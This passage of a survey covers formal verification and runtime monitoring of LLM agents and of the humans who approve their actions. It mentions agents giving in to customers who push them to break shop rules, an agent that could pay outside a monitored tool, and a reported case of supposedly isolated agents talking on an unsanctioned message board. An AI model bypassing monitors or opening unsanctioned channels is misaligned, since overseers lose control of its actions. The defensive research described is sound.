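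which means that the agent either never pays or doesn't pay until a person has approved. This is too weak, because after a single approval the agent can pay anyone any amount, as often as it likes. An approval should cover one particular request r, with its recipient, amount and reference number, and it should count only once. Let W(r) stand for "no payment of r before an approval of r":

W(r) = G ¬pay(r) ∨ (¬pay(r) U approve(r)).

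The full rule is then

W(r) ∧ G(pay(r) → X W(r)).

The second half means that after each payment of r, the agent needs a new approval before it can pay r again.

A runtime monitor for this rule has three states per request. It starts in "no approval", and only two kinds of event can change its state:

| Monitor's state | The person approves r | The agent pays r |
|---|---|---|
| no approval | approved | violation |
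| approved | approved | no approval |
| violation | violation | violation |

A monitor placed between the agent and the payment tool can prevent a violation by blocking the payment and staying in the "no approval" state. A monitor that only watches reports the violation after the money has gone.

### Model checking the program around the language model

An engineer can check the agent before anyone uses it by modelling the surrounding program in detail and assuming that the language model may make any tool call the program permits at each step. This is like modelling a person who may press any button, and it gives a similarly strong guarantee. If no sequence of permitted calls breaks the rule, the rule holds for every language model, including a later version or one that a malicious email has manipulated.

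Suppose the program turns on a flag when the person approves a draft, turns it off after the payment, and lets the agent pay only while the flag is on. The checker can return this counterexample:

1. The agent drafts a payment of €480 and asks for approval.
2. The person approves, and the program turns on the flag.
3. The agent changes the draft to €4,800.
4. The agent pays €4,800.

The programmer forgot to have the code turn off the flag when the draft changes. The checker can find this fault by tracking whether there is a draft, whether the flag is on, and whether the draft has changed since the approval. These give at most eight combinations, and the checker can ignore all amounts.

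A free choice is a poor model for questions about progress. The property "the agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is false in this model because the agent may keep searching its files forever. The engineer could limit the number of steps and prove that the agent either pays within the limit or hands the invoice to a person.

The result also depends on whether the modelled program matches the real one. Dennis and colleagues avoided this problem by running the unmanned aircraft's actual decision-making program inside the checker. The same should be possible for agents built on language models if a free choice replaces every call to the model. Checking recorded runs against a formula is much easier, but it covers only those runs.

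### Enforcing rules while the agent works

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules that a program enforces at run time. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, the trigger is a transfer of money, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. Other rules can stop the agent, make it carry out a fixed action or have the language model re-examine its plan.

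In the example, the safeguard depends on how the program checks whether a recipient is family. The user regularly sends money to a son called Bob. If the program recognizes family members by first name, a transfer to a new employee called Bob also goes through without approval.

Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, such as to copy sensitive files. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Excluding two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the flaw, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers, acting as the user, examined the flagged programs carefully and let 58 through as harmless, but a busy user might be less careful.

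In another test, the agent controlled a robot arm. The rules prevented every hazardous action in ten categories, such as pouring water on a laptop, but the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

AgentSpec's checks mainly concern the current state and the planned action. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, add rules about the order of actions. Their system, Agent-C, records every tool call with its inputs and results. It handles each new call as follows:

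1. It translates the rules, the record and the proposed call into one logical formula.
2. A solver, which is a program that searches for a way to make a formula true, determines whether the run could still end without breaking a rule.
3. If so, the call goes ahead. If not, or if the solver finds no answer within two minutes, Agent-C discards the call and the language model has to generate another.

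Kamath and colleagues prove that a run that has obeyed the rules so far will still obey them after any call that Agent-C allows. This works well for rules about what must happen before an action. A rule about what must happen afterwards, such as "close every file you open", is harder, because Agent-C can't force the language model to continue. If the model stops too early, the run ends with an error and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

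They tested Agent-C on 115 customer service tasks for an online shop:

| Language model | Safeguard | Obeyed the rules | Obeyed the rules and completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

In 17 further tasks, the customer tried to make the agent break the shop's rules. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the rules in only four and did what the customer wanted in five. With Agent-C, it obeyed them in all 17. Agent-C's advantage over AgentSpec did not hold in every test, since Qwen3-32B completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%).

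The theorem guarantees that the agent obeys the formal rules, but these can be looser than the policy they represent. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The printed formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, a customer could have a refund sent to someone else's gift card.

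In Agent-C's notation, the payment rule might be

Before(pay(r), True, action_confirmed(s), r = s),

which means that every payment must follow a confirmation of the same request. This formula still allows the agent to pay twice after one confirmation. If each request has its own number, adding ¬Seq(pay(r), True, pay(s), r = s) rules out the second payment.

These safeguards also work only for actions that pass through them. An agent that can run its own code might pay through the bank's website without calling the payment tool. The monitor would not detect that payment, so the designer has to make sure that only the payment tool has the bank password.

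### An approval without reading

Now consider a run in which everything works as designed:

| Event | Monitor's state afterwards |
|---|---|
| The agent misreads an invoice for €480 and drafts a payment of €4,800. | no approval |
| The screen shows the draft next to the invoice. | no approval |
| The person presses "approve" within a second, without reading either. | approved |
| The agent pays €4,800. | no approval |

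The run satisfies the formula, because approve(r) means only that the person pressed the button for this request. We could add a condition that the person has read the draft, but the monitor cannot observe reading. It would be more practical to have the person type in the amount from the invoice and let the program compare it with the amount in the draft. The monitor can check that the two amounts match, and in this run they would not.

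Agent-C's record provides even less evidence of approval. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed, which records that the user has approved. The agent calls this tool, so if the language model mistakes "let me think about it" for a yes, the record contains an approval that nobody gave. It would be safer if only the approval button could make this entry. The experiments don't show how often people approve without reading, because another language model played the customers.

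### Checking the messages between agents

When agents of different companies negotiate, neither company can inspect the other's program, but both can check the messages. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) designed a checkpoint for messages in Agent2Agent, a standard that Google introduced for communication between agents. The checkpoint compares each message with the rules of the negotiation, for example that each offer must have the next turn number. It sends back messages that break a rule, marks suspicious ones and logs everything. Albayaydh and Zhao describe this as much lighter than model checking, since it tests individual messages and proves nothing about all possible runs.

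In their main experiment, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A twice as much as B, and the other had the opposite preference. The best division gives each agent all of its preferred good, for a total value of 400, while splitting both goods equally gives 300, or 75% of the best. They ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two language models:

| Language model | Condition | Average share of the best value | Standard deviation |
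|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed message format | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed format and checkpoint | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | fixed message format | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | fixed format and checkpoint | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

All these negotiations ended in agreement. The checkpoint made the results more consistent but hardly better on average, and the smaller model did little better than an equal split.

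One of the printed rules is probably a mistake. It requires the two agents' most recent requests for a good to add up to no more than 100%. If one agent asks for 60% of A, the other may then ask for at most 40%, which is what the first offer already left for it. Agents that followed this rule could never make competing demands, although most bargaining starts that way. If the checkpoint enforced the rule, that might explain some of the greater consistency.

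In a second experiment, three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90 and bid for it in secret. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, so no bidder could gain by misstating its value. With both language models, the agent with the highest value won all 30 auctions. That agent always bid exactly 90 when it ran on Llama 4 Scout, but on Llama 3.1 8B it did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the auction's guarantee of honesty doesn't automatically carry over to language models. But the auction guarantees only that an honest bid never does worse than any other, and here any bid above 65 would have won at the same price if the others bid honestly. A checkpoint couldn't recognize the untruthful bids, because a bidder's true value doesn't appear in any message. The researchers knew the values because they had set them.

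Checking messages also assumes that all communication passes through the checkpoint, and models of several agents make a similar assumption if they include only the planned channels. These assumptions can be false. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a proof that relied on their isolation would not apply.

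### Which agent caused the failure?

When a team of language-model agents fails, developers often give the transcript to another language model and ask it which agent was at fault and at which step. Researchers call this automated failure attribution. The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs, each annotated with the faulty agent and step.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, compared eight methods on it. With the language model GLM-5.2, the benchmark's three original methods and their own gave these results:

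| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole transcript at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Judge one step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Repeatedly pick the half that contains the error | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |

DeFA works out which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards through these links. In one run, a team of agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieved the rankings at step 12, another compared them at step 16, and the team gave the wrong answer at step 19. The retrieved table was correct, but the second agent had overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, so DeFA identified step 16 as the source of the error, as the annotators had.

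Another approach is to train a language model to find the cause of a failure. *AgenTracer* reports that the best reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate at this, and that a small model trained on failures with known causes outperformed much larger ones by up to 18.18%.

Results also depend on where the correct answers come from. *Who&When Pro* takes successful runs, replays them up to a certain step and inserts one error, which produced 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only errors that turned success into failure, so the cause is known from the experiment rather than from someone's reading of the transcript. On a sample of these runs, DeFA found the correct agent in 85.4% of cases and the correct step in 80.3%. Part of the improvement may come from inserted errors being easier to spot than natural ones.

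Even the better methods are not accurate enough to assign blame. DeFA named the wrong agent in 51 of 184 runs on Who&When, whereas a judge as defined by Küsters, Truderung and Vogt must never blame a party that followed the rules. A method that is right most of the time can still help a developer decide where to start looking.

### How does this compare with the counterfactual definitions?

The goal in these benchmarks is to find the decisive error, which Deng and colleagues define as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This definition is counterfactual, but it differs from the three-condition definition of passive responsibility in two ways.

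An analysis that looks only for the decisive error identifies only the earliest error. In the run with the unread approval, that is the agent's misreading of the invoice, so only the agent is blamed. By the three-condition definition, the person is responsible too, because refusing approval would have prevented the payment whatever the agent did. Such an analysis would therefore tend to overlook supervisors who fail to catch a mistake.

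It also requires that correcting a single step would have been enough to prevent the failure. Suppose one agent gets the amount of a payment wrong and another gets the account number wrong. Correcting only one mistake still leaves the payment wrong, so there is no decisive error, just as no single doctor could have changed the hospital panel's unanimous vote. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several steps to count as causes of a failure and has the language model give a reason and a better action for each.

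Most methods also never test the counterfactual. DeFA asks a language model to judge whether a corrected step would have led to success, but doesn't run the corrected version. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a transcript alone isn't enough to distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They propose restoring the system to the moment before the suspected error, changing only the supposed cause, and letting the agent continue.

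Restoring a saved test environment exactly can be hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied this in an environment where tools failed at random, using a fixed program instead of a language model. They saved the environment in 24 states and compared restored copies with the original runs. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved this too, all copies matched the original runs. The mismatches did not change any final result in this test, so comparing only the results would have missed them.

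Language models usually add their own randomness, so a single rerun proves little. Suppose the agent fails in nine of ten reruns with the original step and in two of ten with a corrected one. The original step seems to have raised the risk of failure from about 20% to about 90%. This comparison fits Gladyshev and colleagues' definitions of responsibility for risk better than a yes-or-no test does. An investigator can rerun the agent as often as necessary, but can't return the person who approved the payment to the state they were in before they approved it.

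## What does a proof about modelled people say about real people?

Nobody can rerun a person's decisions under identical conditions, so a verifier has to rely on a model of what people do. A proof about that model also holds for the real system if real people stay within the behaviours the model allows and the rest of the model is accurate. If someone does something the model doesn't allow, the system may still be safe, but the proof no longer shows that it is.

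Bolton and colleagues describe formal verification as a way to prove things about "an appropriately scaled model of a system". It is hard to know which model of a person is appropriate. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, point out that engineers can model a machine because they design it, and can model its surroundings from what they know of the field. A model of a person has to cover psychological and social factors that are hard to describe exactly. Feng, in *Quantitative Verification for Human-CPS*, sees a gap between psychologists' models of the mind, which are too complex to verify, and the simple models used in verification, which leave out too much about the operator.

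### Freedom in the model and blame in the verdict

Suppose the alarm sounds one second before the machine acts. Here are three ways to model the supervisor:

| What the modelled supervisor does | Is harm impossible? | Can the supervisor prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|
| always presses stop in time | yes | yes |
| may or may not press stop in time | no | yes |
| never manages to press stop in time | no | no |

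The model in the middle row is the most permissive, since it allows everything the other two allow. A safety proof that used it would be stronger but harder to obtain, as with the model of a person who may press any button. No such proof is possible here, because the model includes the case where the supervisor lets harm happen.

Claims about ability work the other way round. The claim "the supervisor can prevent harm" is true in the middle model, even if real supervisors need three seconds to react and so belong in the bottom row. After an accident, the supervisor would count as responsible under the three-condition definition for not pressing a button that no human could have reached in time.

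Extra options can also shift responsibility between people. Suppose two operators can stop a machine only by turning their keys together, and neither does. The pair is responsible for the harm. Then suppose the modeller adds an emergency switch next to the first operator, although the switch in the real control room is behind a locked door. The first operator could now have prevented the harm alone, so the pair is no longer a smallest group that could have prevented it, and the second operator is no longer responsible in the model.

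One model of a person is therefore rarely enough. An engineer should include everything people might plausibly do when proving safety, but only what they can reliably do when proving that a person keeps control.

### Replaying a model's predictions on a drone simulator

Few formal models of this kind have been compared directly with a working system. *Checking formal verification models for human-automation interaction* (van Paassen, Bolton and Jiménez, 2014) reports one such comparison, using Paparazzi, an open-source ground control station for drones. A program replayed the model's predictions on the real control software, which was connected to a simulated drone, and no human operators took part.

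In the model, an operator launches a drone, sends it along the edge of a site, has it survey an area and brings it back before the battery runs out. The operator follows a task model in the style of Bolton and Bass. The battery level falls in steps of 0.1 volts, each worth about 18 seconds of engine use. The operator takes off only with at least 12 volts, turns back when the level drops below 10.2, and checks the battery at least every five steps, or about 90 seconds. The model checker proved that the drone always lands at the proper site. When the researchers lengthened the interval between checks, the model checker found a run in which the drone came down somewhere else.

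This modelled operator cannot forget to check the battery. If five steps pass without a check, the modelled drone stops moving and its battery stops draining until the operator looks. van Paassen and colleagues added this rule to force the operator model to switch between its two tasks, and they note that the real system has nothing like it. The proof therefore assumes an operator who checks every 90 seconds without fail, so it doesn't cover one who becomes absorbed in the survey and forgets.

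For the comparison, they had the model checker produce five flights. A script turned the operator's actions into clicks on the control station, waiting each time until the simulated drone had reached the expected state. All five flights could be completed, with these battery levels at the end:

| Flight | Formal model | Simulated drone | Difference in engine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.2 V | 10.6 V | 72 s |
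| Area survey first | 10.6 V | 10.2 V | 72 s |
| North-east wind | 10.3 V | 10.1 V | 36 s |
| South-west wind | 10.6 V | 10.2 V | 72 s |
| Strong south-west wind | 10.2 V | 10.0 V | 36 s |

van Paassen and colleagues call these differences relatively small. But 0.4 volts is four steps, almost as long as the operator may go between checks. In four of the five flights, the simulated drone also had less charge left than the model predicted, which is the dangerous direction for a proof that the drone gets home. All five flights ended with plenty of charge, since the battery counts as dead only at 8.9 volts. A flight that only just gets home in the model might not do so in the simulator. An engineer could allow for this by repeating the proof with a battery that loses an extra 0.4 volts per flight.

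The agreement is also partly built in, because the researchers had timed each part of a flight by flying the same simulator by hand.

A larger problem is that replaying the model's runs shows only that the simulator can do what the model does, at least in five cases. A safety proof requires the reverse, that the model includes everything the real system and its operators do. To test this, researchers would have to record people flying the drone and check whether the model allows each recorded run. Van Paassen and colleagues acknowledge that their runs weren't varied enough for a proper test, and say that such a comparison is no substitute for verification.

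### Matching the average but not the extremes

A study of syringe pumps did involve people. Niezen and Eslambolchilar (2016), in *A Human Operator Model for Medical Device Interaction Using Behavior-Based Hybrid Automata*, modelled someone entering a number with four keys, which raise or lower it in large or small steps. Holding a key makes the number change faster and faster. The modelled person holds a key while the number is far from the target and taps when it is close. After crossing the target more than twice, the person uses only the small-step keys. The model also includes a reaction delay and some random error.

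They ran the model 33 times for each of 20 numbers from hospital pump logs, and compared it with a laboratory study in which 33 people had entered the same numbers. The average times were close. For 56.7, people took 19.7 seconds and the model 21.4. The highest values that appeared on the display along the way did not always match:

| Number to enter | Highest value with people | Highest value with the model |
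|---|---|---|
| 56.7 | 70 | 70 |
| 45.8 | 90 | 60 |
| 40.8 | 70 | 50 |
| 11.1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2.08 | 6 | 3 |

People reached a higher maximum value than the model for 10 of the 20 numbers, and the model reached a higher one for only one number. Safety properties usually concern such extremes. An engineer who trusted the model might conclude that the display never goes above 60 on the way to 45.8, although at least one person reached 90. Overshooting is harmless if the person corrects it, but someone who confirmed too early could set a dose that large.

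Niezen and Eslambolchilar intend the model for comparing early designs, and average times may be good enough for that. They used the laboratory data to decide when the modelled person switches to the small keys, so comparing the model with those data is not a fully independent test.

Mismatches can also help improve a model. Rukšėnas, Back and colleagues (2009), in *Verification-guided modelling of salience and cognitive load*, wrote rules for how a heavy mental load weakens the cues that remind people what to do next. They verified the interface of a fire-engine dispatch task, compared the results with experiments on the same task, and used the comparison to refine the rules. The refined rules need testing on new data, since they will tend to fit the experiments used to refine them.

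### What had to go to make a pain pump checkable

A model may leave out important behaviour because the checker can't handle it. In *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System*, Bolton and Bass describe trying to verify a Baxter Ipump, which gives patients pain medication within limits that a health worker programs. The pump has a small screen, a key lock and eight buttons. Their first model let the operator take any valid action at any time, and they checked whether this operator could program a prescription correctly.

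The first model was too large. The checker needed more than 24 hours to convert it into a binary decision diagram and then ran out of memory. After a series of cuts to the model, the whole check took about 5.9 hours, including 5.4 hours to build the diagram.

Some of the changes affected only how the model stored numbers. Others removed parts of the pump, and with them things that people do:

| Removed from the model | Human task that could no longer be checked |
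|---|---|
| most of the possible prescriptions | programming any of the others |
| the choice between millilitres, milligrams and micrograms | picking the right unit |
| filling the tube and giving the initial dose | repeating the filling until the air is out, or stopping the dose early |
| the lock and security code | unlocking and locking the pump |
| the screen going blank after three seconds, and the alert that follows | responding to either |

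One would expect mistakes in several of these places. Someone who confuses milligrams with micrograms is wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the screen goes blank when a nurse stops pressing buttons, perhaps because a patient has called. A proof about the smaller model would not cover either situation.

Bolton and Bass also wanted a model with interchangeable parts that human factors engineers could read easily, but they had to compromise on both goals. For example, the pump shows a dose as separate digits, but the model had to store it as a whole number, ten times the actual dose, to avoid decimals. They attribute much of the difficulty to the pump's many numerical settings and think a device with more procedures and fewer numbers might be easier to verify.

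Restricting the operator to a procedure doesn't necessarily make the check faster. The operator has fewer possible actions, but the checker also has to track where they are in the procedure.

### A tired operator who never fails

Even if the researchers choose the right assumptions, a slip in writing them down can change the modelled person completely. In the drone model by Feng and colleagues, fatigue is supposed to make a good image less likely. In the version without a game, PRISM's listing treats a tired operator with a high workload as one would expect: the image is good with probability accuracy × fatigue factor, and otherwise bad. In the game version, the corresponding line ends like this:

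`accu_load2*fd:(s'=1) + (1-accu_load2*fd):(s'=1)`

Here `s'=1` means a good image and `s'=2` means a bad one. Both outcomes lead to a good image, so an operator who is both tired and busy always succeeds. The downloadable game file from PRISM contains the same line.

The effect is easy to calculate with the numbers used earlier, an accuracy of 0.9 at low workload and 0.7 at high workload, and a fatigue factor of 0.8:

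| Operator | Chance of a good image | Expected wait at a waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| rested | 0.80 | 2.5 units |
| tired, as intended | 0.64 | 5.6 units |
| tired, as listed for the game | 0.86 | 1.6 units |

The operator as listed works better tired than rested. It would get a good image half the time even with a fatigue factor of 0, which should make success impossible.

Feng and colleagues may have used a different version of the file, so this observation about the published listing doesn't show that their results are wrong.

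A model checker would not report the mistake, because the line is valid code and its probabilities add up to 1. A simple test that could reveal it is to make the operator tire after fewer images. The mission should then take longer, but with the numbers above, the listed model would predict a shorter one. Lowering the fatigue factor would be a poor test, because it still has the expected effect at low workload, making the mission longer.

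### People who learn, differ and change their minds

A model that describes operators correctly today may be wrong about them next year. Wang and Pinto list trust, complacency, boredom and vigilance among the hidden states that researchers use to predict how people perform. All of these can change as people gain experience with a machine.

Suppose a machine proposes a harmful action in 1 of every 100 tasks, and the supervisor catches 95% of them. That leaves 5 harmful actions in 10,000 tasks. The manufacturer then improves the machine so that it proposes a harmful action in only 1 of every 200 tasks. The supervisor now sees fewer errors, pays less attention and catches 80%. That leaves 10 harmful actions in 10,000 tasks, twice as many as before. An engineer who still assumed the supervisor caught 95% would have predicted that the number would fall by half.

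A model can include trust as an extra variable, for example with the levels low, medium and high, and the checker can handle this as long as the model is not too large. It is difficult to measure how quickly trust rises and how much it reduces attention. Wang and Pinto note that researchers don't even have an agreed formal definition of workload, and that different measures of it often give conflicting results. There is also evidence that people perform worse when they have too little to do. Feng and colleagues' model cannot represent this effect, because it has only two levels of workload and the operator is more accurate at the lower one.

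Numbers measured in one group may not fit another. *ATIM* (2026), a study of action times in a simulated nuclear control room, treated students and experienced operators as separate groups when they looked up and verified readings on a screen. If a company bases a five-second limit for pressing stop on its most experienced operators, a newcomer who takes as long as newcomers usually do may look negligent in the log. In the syringe pump study, only 5 of the 33 people already knew this kind of key, from stopwatches and alarm clocks, so a nurse who programs a pump every day may behave quite differently.

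People also revise their goals. Bolton and Bass's check of the pain pump compares the values the operator enters with a prescription. If a doctor halves the dose while the nurse is programming the pump, the nurse should enter the new dose, but this would count as a mistake in a model with a fixed prescription. Similarly, a rescue commander who abandons a planned search because a survivor has appeared elsewhere would seem to be disobeying the plan. The modeller can let the goal change during a run, but then has to specify who may change it and when the others find out.

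One way to deal with these differences is to decide how large an error the system can tolerate. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) suggests this for cars that predict what human drivers will do. The engineer sets a maximum acceptable difference between the model and real drivers, based on how wrong the predictions can be before the car's driving becomes unsafe. Even if the car can tolerate the errors, the engineer should measure and report them.

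### Can a proof earn the public's trust?

Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, makes a broader criticism of researchers who verify trust as a fixed property. Trust grows when a system works well, falls after a failure and may recover. A proof that trust always stays above a certain level, for example, would mean that people go on trusting a system after it has failed them, which is undesirable.

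This argument applies to proofs about trust, which most safety proofs don't cover. But the paper also argues that correct safety proofs can leave the public unconvinced. Engineers might verify that a diagnostic program is accurate and fair, while doctors still distrust it because they can't tell how it reaches a diagnosis, and administrators hesitate because nobody knows who would be liable. Salehi Fathabadi calls it "certification theatre" when a system meets all its formal requirements but leaves such concerns unanswered. *The Trust-Safety Divide* (Salehi Fathabadi, 2025) makes a similar point about robots, whose safety proofs often fail to make people trust them.

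Under the proposed remedy, Participatory Verification, the people a system affects would help choose the properties, settle conflicts between values such as privacy and accountability, and challenge the assumptions behind a proof. Engineers would translate the agreed values into formulas and present the results in terms that everyone involved can understand.

The paper illustrates this with automated vehicles at a junction but reports no implementation or tests with people, and the formulas show how much work remains. One of them has the form

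G(new evidence → F trust adapts),

which means that whenever somebody takes in new evidence about the system, their trust eventually adapts to it according to agreed criteria. As with the supervisor's reply, "eventually" has no deadline, so trust that adapts ten years later would satisfy the formula. In the example, it is also the vehicles whose trust adapts, and what they trust is the junction's signals. The formula doesn't mention passengers or pedestrians.

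Another formula requires an understandable explanation for every routing decision. Somebody has to label an explanation "understandable", and the checker will accept that label even if no passenger understands the explanation.

The paper also proposes dividing responsibility for every outcome into shares that add up to 1. Even the two cars on the icy road that both brake and still collide would have shares adding up to 1, although Mu and Najib's method gives each a share of 0. Salehi Fathabadi wants the shares to describe causal contribution and help people learn, which makes this division less unfair than it would be if the shares measured blame. An insurer might still read them as blame.

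The best reply to the criticism is that the assumptions in a formal model are at least explicit. An assumption such as "the supervisor answers at least 95% of alarms within ten seconds" is specific enough to be false, unlike a manager's promise that "staff will keep an eye on the machine", so anyone who has worked a night shift can dispute the figure before the system goes into use.

Writing assumptions down can also reveal problems. Masci, Curzon and colleagues used a proof tool to analyse a field study of an emergency dispatch centre. They report that this helped researchers state their assumptions, test whether their descriptions were consistent and find situations that needed a closer look. They think formal methods and studies of people at work complement each other.

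This reply is compatible with Participatory Verification, since people can only challenge an assumption they know about. Nurses might have objected, for example, if someone had told them that a proof about their pump left out the choice of units. But a formula in a technical appendix is open to inspection only in theory, so Salehi Fathabadi is right that engineers have to explain it to the people it concerns.

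Once the system is in use, a monitor can check some of the proof's assumptions about people. For example, it can record how long supervisors take to answer and, if they become too slow, switch the machine to a mode that doesn't depend on them. However, it cannot detect whether supervisors understood what they approved.

Low miss rates are also hard to confirm when alarms are rare. To be 95% confident that supervisors miss fewer than one alarm in twenty, a company would need to see them answer 59 in a row, assuming that misses are independent. For one in a thousand, it would need almost 3,000. A reliable machine may take years to produce that many alarms. The company could add test alarms that look like real ones, but too many would teach supervisors to ignore alarms.
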